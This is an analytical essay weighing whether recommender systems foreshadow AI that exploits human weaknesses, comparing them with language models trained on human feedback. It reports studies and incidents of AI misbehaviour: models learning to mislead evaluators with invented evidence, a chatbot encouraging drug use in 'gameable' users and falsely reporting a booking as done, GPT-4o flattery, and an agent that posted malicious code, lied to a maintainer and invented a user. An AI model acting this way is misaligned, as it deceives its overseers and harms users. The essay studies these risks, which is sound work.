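Nobody has measured whether better recommenders increase the share of use that people regret. Some writers on AI safety nevertheless treat recommenders as an early case of software that exploits human weaknesses, and infer that much more capable systems will exploit them much better. This inference assumes that recommenders have become stronger optimizers, that engagement rose as a result, that part of the rise came from exploiting weaknesses, and that the same relation will hold for far stronger optimizers.

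### Published versions and their critics

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that a system rewarded for clicks will learn what people like and also "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." On this account, people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the system pushes people toward extremes. Russell ends the passage by extrapolating to more capable systems: "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do."

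zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a discussion thread, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubts that current ones do. Changing a person is hard, so any reward from it would be swamped by noise and by the larger gain from showing people what they already like to click. Another participant, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a by-product. reallyeli also proposed a test: if extreme content did not make people more predictable, would training still produce a model that shows it?

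A user could end up equally radicalized under either explanation, but the two lead to different forecasts. If the change in views is a by-product, a stronger optimizer will find the most clickable items more reliably, and people's views will shift only as much as those items happen to shift them. If the change is itself rewarded, a stronger optimizer will search for whatever changes people most. Simulated recommenders have learned to do this, but no field experiment has tested whether real ones do.

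*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, argues that making recommenders serve people's considered wishes would help with doing the same for much more capable AI, because both involve problems such as learning what people value from limited feedback. It also describes current recommenders as extremely addictive. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that its evidence didn't establish a major problem, and in October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was weak and speculative.

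In their exchange with Shah, one of the two maintained that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning can take complex new sequences of actions toward a goal. Shah thought most such systems are better described as repeating what worked in the past. The difference matters for extrapolation because a system that repeats past successes can use a weakness only after some item has happened to exploit it, while a system that plans could find weaknesses that no existing item exploits.

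### How far the existing evidence goes

The first two premises are mostly sound, but the premise about exploits remains open. Newer models predict responses better on the same data, and in randomized tests they have raised engagement, though usually by less than 2% per launch. In a Netflix simulation, returning to matrix factorization reduced engagement by only 4%.

Extrapolating directly from these results gives a modest forecast. In Kuaishou's comparison of two model sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters added 0.64 percentage points to watch time. If every further tenfold increase did the same, a model a million times as large would add about 4 points. It would add even less if the gains leveled off as models grew. Russell had in mind much more than a 4% increase in viewing, so the argument needs a reason to expect future systems to depart from the trend.

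A small rise in total engagement can conceal a large rise in exploitation. Suppose someone spends 50 minutes a day on an app but would choose 40 in advance. A new model raises the total to 52 minutes but makes the feed less worthwhile, so the person would now choose only 32. Total use has risen by 4%, while unwanted use has doubled from 10 minutes to 20.

### Total time, time per item and exploits

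The argument requires evidence that individual exploits are getting stronger. Most of the available evidence is about total engagement, and some is about engagement per item, which can change independently of the total.

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) uses the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users, who had requested them from the company under European data protection law. The users averaged 29 minutes on their first day and more than 50 minutes a day after 120 days, and they watched about 45% of videos to the end throughout. Their total viewing time therefore grew because they watched more videos, not because they watched each one for longer. Engagement per video did rise by one measure. At the start, users liked 6% of videos from accounts they didn't follow, and after 120 days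 they liked 12%.

The study had no comparison group, so the growth may reflect habit or greater familiarity with the app, as well as TikTok learning more about each user. The growth isn't evidence about better models. Zannettou and colleagues also counted only days when a person opened TikTok, which would hide any decline in how often people returned.

*WatchLens* (2026) reports a small experiment on what a video site recommends on the page where a video plays. One group got videos similar to the current one and the other got a more varied selection. Engagement was higher with similar videos on all four measures, with the largest relative difference in total viewing per session. People offered varied videos went back to the home feed more often but left the site at about the same rate. In Kuaishou's experiments with a wider search, by contrast, people watched fewer videos but spent longer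 on each.

None of these results shows how strong any exploit was. To measure that, researchers would have to know what a person intended before seeing an item, what they did afterwards, and whether they would reject the change on reflection. Viewing time can miss an exploit entirely, since a clip that convinces someone to buy a worthless supplement may last only 30 seconds. Experiments on persuasion by language models come closer to measuring this, but they don't involve a feed.

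### The best item in a fixed pool

A simple model shows why better selection might have limited effects. Suppose the appeal of items to one person follows a bell curve, and the recommender picks the item with the highest predicted appeal. As in the earlier examples, that item's expected appeal is ρ·m(n) standard deviations above average, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true appeal and m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws. For large pools, m(n) grows very slowly, roughly as √(2·ln n). The value of m(n) is 3.2 for 1,000 items, 4.9 for a million and 6.1 for a billion.

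If ρ is 0.6 today, perfect prediction would multiply the top item's advantage over the average by 1/0.6, or 1.67, a gain of two thirds. The real limit is probably lower. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, and attributes this to people's unpredictability rather than to bad algorithms. If ρ could never exceed 0.75, better prediction could add at most 25%.

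This limit depends on appeal following a bell curve, in which extremely appealing items are very rare. If the logarithm of appeal follows a bell curve instead, each standard deviation multiplies appeal by about 2.7. The distribution then has a heavy tail, with a few items far more appealing than the rest. In the table, ρ is the correlation with appeal in the bell-curve case and with the logarithm of appeal in the heavy-tailed case.

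| Pool | ρ | Bell curve: standard deviations above average | Heavy tail: approximate multiple of the median item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.2 | 26 |
| 1 million | 0.6 | 2.9 | 18 |
| 1 million | 1 | 4.9 | 130 |
| 1 billion | 0.6 | 3.7 | 39 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 6.1 | 440 |

With a million items, perfect prediction now makes the top item about seven times as appealing, instead of adding two thirds to its advantage.

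*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) derives a general limit for systems that generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For large n, the limit grows in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for a bell curve and smaller for heavier tails. Going from 1,000 to a million answers doubles log n, which raises the limit by a factor of 1.4 if θ is 2 and by a factor of 4 if θ is 0.5.

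Videos may vary much less in their appeal to a single viewer than in their popularity. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, an account's most viewed TikTok video is on average 64 times as popular as its median video. But a recommender can turn a small difference in appeal into a huge difference in views by showing the slightly better video to everyone. A short clip's length also limits how long it can hold someone's attention, but not how much it can affect their spending or beliefs.

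### When temptation has the heavier tail

Engagement reflects both what people value and what tempts them against their own judgment, so selecting harder for engagement need not increase both. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyzes a similar problem in training language models, where a score is the sum of true value and an independent error. Selecting for higher scores keeps raising true value if the error has a light tail, but if the tail is heavy enough, the highest scores come almost entirely from error and true value ends up no better than average. In a feed, the error would be whatever draws people in but that they would reject on reflection.

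Suppose the ordinary appeal of items follows a bell curve, but one item in 10,000 also contains a trick that makes it 6 standard deviations more tempting. A recommender that predicts engagement perfectly would pick a trick item about 1% of the time from a pool of 100, 10% of the time from 1,000, just over 60% of the time from 10,000, and almost always from 100,000. Someone who had studied only pools of 100 would reasonably conclude that the recommender finds good matches. A similar switch from good matches to tricks could happen in a pool of constant size when a model becomes able to predict which items contain the trick.

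In this example, engagement would also jump. The top item from a pool of 100,000 would score about 7.5, compared with 4.4 if there were no tricks. Published tests of new ranking models haven't shown such jumps in average engagement. This is some evidence that recommenders haven't found a trick that works on most people, but much weaker evidence that they haven't found tricks that work on a few.

### Items made to order

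A recommender that only selects items can't show anyone something more engaging than the best item in its pool, but a system that generates media can. If appeal follows a bell curve, though, the best of a billion random drafts would be only 25% further above average than the best of a million.

Refining the best draft works much better than drafting at random. Suppose the system starts with an average item, makes 1,000 variants whose appeal varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, keeps the best and repeats the process. Each round adds 0.3 × 3.24, or about 0.97 standard deviations, so ten rounds produce an item 9.7 standard deviations above average. Random drafting would need more than 10²¹ items to produce one that good.

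The calculation assumes that every round has as much room for improvement as the last and that the system can identify the best variant. If its predictions correlate with true appeal at 0.6, ten rounds reach only 5.8. Repeated selection can also favor items that exploit prediction errors. Kuaishou's developers saw something like this when their network raised its predicted scores without a significant change in what people did.

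Testing the variants on real viewers would correct such errors. If each variant needed 1,000 viewers, ten rounds would take 10 million showings, which is few for an app that serves billions of videos a day. But this would produce an item that works on many people. Fitting an item to one person the same way would take at least 10,000 videos. A typical user of the Chinese short-video platform that Luo studied sees about 400 a day, so this would take at least 25 days. Exploits tailored to an individual would therefore have to rely mostly on prediction.

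### Why the gains might level off

Users of that platform spend about 1.8 hours a day on it, so their use could grow about ninefold before it filled 16 waking hours. Growth would probably slow long before that, as each extra minute displaced something more important. But the length of the day limits only total engagement, not the strength of an exploit, since a person can make a ruinous decision in ten minutes.

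Mature systems may also have little left to gain, which would explain why typical launches at YouTube raise its main metric by only a few hundredths of a percent. Luo's experiment is evidence against this explanation. Its sleep-reminder campaign gave each user at most one boosted video, about one in 400 of the videos served in a day, yet raised total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, more than ten times a typical watch-time gain from a new production algorithm.

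According to Luo, the recommender had been stuck in an "inaction zone" because it showed some people too few celebrity videos to learn that those people liked them. After the campaign, users' feeds contained more videos about games, anime and sports, which appeal to similar audiences, and fewer about books and cars. Ordinary launches may therefore produce small gains because such systems explore too little, rather than because they are close to a limit.

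People also adapt. The effect on total use fell from about 2% in the campaign week to about 1% over the next six weeks, and then became too small to detect. The effect on late-night use faded more slowly, and such use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, people stop using an app altogether once a visit would leave them worse off overall. That would limit how much a platform could exploit its users, provided they recognize what is happening.

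Rivals' improvements cancel some of each platform's gains, and average time on social media appears to have fallen since 2022 despite better models. But competition also gives a company that is losing users more reason to adopt whatever keeps them, including exploits it would otherwise avoid.

### Why a stronger system might break the trend

A longer planning horizon can make a strategy worthwhile for the first time. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender gave up early clicks to strengthen users' political attachments. By the earlier rough calculation, that tactic gains more clicks than it loses only if the system plans at least 15 recommendations ahead. A system that planned 14 ahead would never use it, and its behavior would give no sign that a slightly longer horizon would change that. Deployed systems have mostly planned over hours or days.

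Understanding content could matter as much. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes recommenders as largely limited to finding patterns in behavior, without common sense. They still find some crude tricks, such as advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus, which spread because so few people click on any advertisement that a little morbid curiosity counts as success. Such a system can identify an image that works only after showing it to many people. A model that understood why people clicked could apply the same idea to material nobody had seen yet.

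Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system can't learn people's values from their behavior without also learning about their irrationalities, which it could then exploit. It might also mistake an irrationality for a value. A model that learns that someone watches cooking videos on Sundays and gambling videos when upset predicts their viewing better in both cases. Higher accuracy therefore makes it more able both to help that person and to exploit them, and how it uses that ability depends on its objective.

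Past averages can also be a poor guide when a few successes account for most of the gains. A study of experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, whose abstract is quoted in the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, found "extremely fat tails" in the quality of the ideas tested, meaning that a few were far better than the rest. Instagram's addition of Reels, which raised time spent by almost half, was one such success, though it was a new format rather than just a better model. A large gain could therefore follow a long run of small ones, but it wouldn't necessarily be an exploit.

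Each of these is a reason to think a jump is possible, but none shows how likely it is. We can't estimate the probability from the engagement data either, because the data come from systems that lacked the longer horizons and generated media.

### What small averages can hide

In Luo's experiment, 18.5% of the treatment group received a sleep reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the campaign added reminders for about one person in six. If it affected use only through those reminders, the 2.18% average rise in use came from a rise of about 13.5% among these people, and their late-night use nearly doubled. At the platform's average of 1.8 hours a day, a 13.5% rise is about 15 minutes.

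It is unclear whether this was an exploit. Luo regards it as the discovery of real demand that the recommender had missed. But some people who stayed up later after a bedtime reminder might have regretted it the next morning, and the experiment didn't measure regret.

Other studies also find that effects differ greatly between people, but the heaviest users are not always the most affected. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) fitted an economic model of addiction to two public sets of viewing records. Its measure of addiction intensity was close to zero for people who rarely watched short videos and highest for those who watched moderately often. The measure comes from viewing patterns, so it can't distinguish a compulsion from a growing hobby.

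*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) compared five groups of users, from least to most toxic, in a large experiment that replaced ranked feeds with randomly chosen posts. The change led the three most toxic groups to share fewer toxic posts, and fewer posts overall, but had no significant effect on the least toxic group. However, people with random feeds shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw, and this increase was greatest in the most toxic group. Ranking had evidently shown these people material they wanted, and they still wanted it when they saw less of it. The experiment can't show whether earlier years of ranking had helped to create that desire.

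Platforms could look for concentrated effects by counting the people whose use doubles. Suppose a new model leads one person in 10,000 to double their use and affects nobody else. Average use rises by 0.01%, only a third of the standard error in the earlier example of a test with 20 million people in each group. A count would detect the effect easily. If one person in 200 doubles their use in a typical month anyway, each group would have about 100,000 such people, and the new model would add 2,000 to one of them. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √200,000, or about 450 people. The published live tests of new ranking models report average changes in engagement and retention, which would miss this effect.

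## How recommenders differ from AI trained against human evaluators

People who extrapolate from recommenders are usually thinking of other AI systems, especially language models that learn from human approval. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer collects human evaluators' ratings of a model's answers, trains a reward model to predict those ratings, and then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model does much the same job as the ranking model in a feed, since both predict a human response so that software can get more of it. But evaluators rate answers as part of their job, which puts them in a very different position from people scrolling through a feed in their free time.

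### From viewers to evaluators

| | Recommender | AI trained against human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Habitual behavior, such as watching one more video | A considered verdict, such as whether an answer is correct |
| What the system can do | Choose among existing items | Compose any text, including arguments for its own answer |
| Feedback | Billions of clicks and watch times, almost free | Far fewer ratings, which cost money |
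| The person's situation | Alone and at leisure | Paid, often trained, and able to check |
| After an error comes to light | The person may leave or tap "see less" | The developer can correct the rating, retrain the model or withdraw it |

Recommenders are a weaker analogy for AI trained against human evaluators because the two target different weaknesses. The best evidence that feeds exploit people concerns self-control, but temptation does little to get a wrong proof past a mathematician, who has to be convinced of something false. A mistaken approval is also easier to identify than time a user didn't want to spend on a feed. If an evaluator approves a program but would have rejected it on seeing the bug, the approval was a mistake by the evaluator's own standard, and testing the program can reveal it.

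A language model can make the evaluator's job harder by writing a new argument for every answer and tailoring it to the reader.

Recommenders get much more feedback than AI trained against human evaluators. At 400 videos a day each, 250 users of the platform that Luo studied produce 100,000 responses daily, which would be a large set of ratings for a reward model. A system with less feedback has fewer chances to learn what fools people. But a reward model trained on fewer ratings also predicts approval less accurately, and the language model can exploit its mistakes.

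Training, pay and the ability to check a model's work help evaluators avoid mistakes only if they have enough time. A company's response to errors also depends partly on how it makes money. A recommender platform earns as much from an hour the user regrets as from any other, at least until the user leaves. A company that sells a coding model will lose customers if the code fails, so it has a reason to look for errors its evaluators missed. However, penalizing only the errors that someone catches can teach a model to make errors that go undetected.

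### Overoptimizing a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how hard a system can optimize against a reward model before its answers get worse. Paying people to judge the answers at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized a language model against these imperfect proxies.

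The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as a recommender picks the top item from a pool. Let d be the distance between the resulting answers and what the model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling:

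d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score then follows one of two curves, depending on the method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

In both, α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 with 10 answers to choose from, 1.00 with 100, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. The score peaks at about 150 answers, where d = α/(2β) = 2. Beyond that, the system picks answers that score higher on the proxy but lower on the gold model.

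Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the earlier work found no explicit law for the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4 to judge quality, that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

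Gao and colleagues found evidence against a simple extrapolation to stronger systems when they optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model gained less from optimization, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The amount of optimization mattered more than model size. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are very small by current standards.

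These curves also describe a milder problem than the one in the extrapolation. The language model exploited errors in the proxy, as Kuaishou's OneRec did, not errors in the gold model. A developer can find a proxy's errors by asking the evaluators again, but that doesn't help if the answers have fooled the evaluators themselves.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the more serious possibility on real people. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for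 correct judgments, and the students could run the programs on their own tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

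The answers were barely more correct after training. With the first reward model, the readers did worse than chance. The story models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. The programming models wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, which training simulated by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

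In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in that training setup. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it couldn't distinguish correct answers from plausible ones. The language model was given a version cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The best it could do was guess and then argue well. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but the critics note that those judges had other aids.

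When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and used a newer language model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. They re-ran only one of the three settings, and did so without human evaluators. In the programming task, roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off, and nobody has repeated that experiment with the complete descriptions.

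The critique casts doubt on the size of the original effect and suggests when the effect should appear. When the grader could see the story, being right was an easy way to get a high score, and training made the model right more often. If the grader can't check, a persuasive wrong answer scores as high as a correct one. The grader's inability to check would be a fault in one experiment's code today, but it could become normal if models take on work that people can't follow.

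### When users are the evaluators

Chatbot companies also collect ratings from their customers, who have no training in the task and little reason to check an answer. These customers are much more like viewers of a feed than trained evaluators are.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated such training. A safety-trained Llama model from Meta talked with simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the developers' algorithm retrained the model on those reactions over several rounds. Williams and colleagues remark that developers normally train recommenders this way too. In one setting, a booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

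In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Only some users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage the behavior, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. Using a second model to filter the training data helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

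As in the simulations of user tampering by recommenders, the researchers designed the simulated users to have the weakness. They also supplied the cue that identified gameable users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers, but it shows that training can produce a strategy aimed at gameable users even when they are a small minority. Such a strategy would hardly show up in average ratings.

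On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which probably weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behavior to too much attention to short-term feedback.

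OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, then began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. A team running a feed would have launched on the same evidence. The experts' judgment was more accurate than the A/B test, which supports the claim that trained evaluators are harder to fool, but the case also shows that a company can overrule them. The quick withdrawal is another contrast with feeds, where there is no agreed way to determine that extra viewing was a mistake.

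Experiments published in 2026 suggest why user ratings favor flattery. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. In about 2,000 stories where most Reddit readers thought the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that model more and were more inclined to use it again.

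*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its usual settings. People liked the agreeable chatbot more but felt they had learned more from the challenging one, which resembles the gap between stated and revealed preferences in feeds. The popular chatbot had much the same effect as the agreeable one. The experiment did not test whether stronger models flatter more, and flattery may respond to simple measures. Lee also cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to merely agree cut the number of replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%.

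### Persuasion and model size

The most direct evidence on whether stronger models have more power over people's judgment comes from persuasion experiments. These experiments measure people's judgments before and after an attempt to persuade them, and researchers can separately check whether the claims that changed those judgments were true. Watch time is less direct evidence because it can rise without any change in what people believe.

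In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was the difference between their ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
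|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, same later training | 1.83 |
| Reward model chooses the reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model chooses the reply, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Newer against older version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the individual | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gain from a tenfold increase in compute was small compared with what later training, called post-training, could achieve. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed mainly in post-training, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.19 points that the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Among the leading commercial models, whose makers train them in different ways, size and persuasiveness were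 not reliably related.

The reward model in this study worked much like a recommender. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief. At each turn the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the open models, choosing replies this way increased persuasion about as much as training with 18 times the compute. A modest number of human responses was therefore enough to optimize a system to influence people's judgment, which weakens the argument that the cost of human feedback protects evaluators.

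The main source of persuasion was the number of factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point rise in persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation. Conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average, so this is about one claim every 20 seconds. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Under that instruction, 62% of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

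Some of the shifts in opinion were probably reasonable responses to relevant facts rather than exploits, since most of the claims were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it did not become more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product. But people moved further under settings that produced more false claims, so they can't have been filtering out the falsehoods very well. The participants were taking paid surveys and had no reason to check the claims, and it is unclear how many people would sit through such a conversation outside a paid survey.

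In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. Eight hours of coaching on the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

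This suggests that someone who employs evaluators can protect them by limiting how much a model writes and how fast. Knowing more about the issue appears to help less, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

### The case that the analogy holds

Recommenders and AI trained against human evaluators are both optimized to increase some human response, such as watch time or approval, and neither needs a concept of deception to find what increases it. A feed can raise watch time by finding better videos or ones that are harder to stop watching. Similarly, an AI can gain approval by giving better answers or ones that only seem better, and if seeming better is easier at some point, training will favor it. The GPT-4o update came about this way, through a reward that included users' reactions and an A/B test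 with favorable results.

On this view, the differences between viewers and evaluators are temporary. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes for a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take around 15 minutes to read. An expert with a full day also has too little time if a model has produced a week's reading.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would be in charge and people could not stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, part of his reasoning is that RLHF rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game their grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to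 a five-year-old supervising an adult.

Christiano's example was a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete its task, lied to the software's maintainer, and invented a user to vouch for the code. The episode shows that a current model can try to manipulate a person whose job is to check what goes into a project, which no feed has done. It doesn't show that training on approval produced the behavior, because the maintainer was an obstacle to the task and wasn't grading the model.

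### The case that it fails

Most of the evidence on engagement concerns people who aren't checking anything. Even if people regretted all the viewing that better models added, this would show that they can be tempted, but not whether a careful reader will accept a false proof. The claim that models mislead evaluators therefore needs separate evidence, and the best-known experiment is in doubt.

Evaluators also have tools, time and second opinions, which Wen and colleagues used to measure correctness. The right answers about the stories were those chosen by three to five people with no time limit, and an average of 34 tests per programming problem caught bugs that the students had missed. These slower or more thorough checks exposed wrong answers that had fooled people in a hurry.

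Second opinions are the weakest of these protections. Suppose three evaluators judge independently and the majority decides. If each accepts 41.0% of wrong answers, as the readers did before training, the majority accepts 37%. If each accepts 65.1%, as they did after training, the majority accepts 72%, which is worse than relying on one evaluator. Real evaluators are also unlikely to be independent, since an argument that fools one may well fool another. Running the program on tests is a stronger protection because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the model's argument is, although a model can still learn to pass an incomplete set of tests.

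Christiano accepts part of this reply. According to the summary of his interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether checking works today than about whether it will still work when models are far more capable than people.
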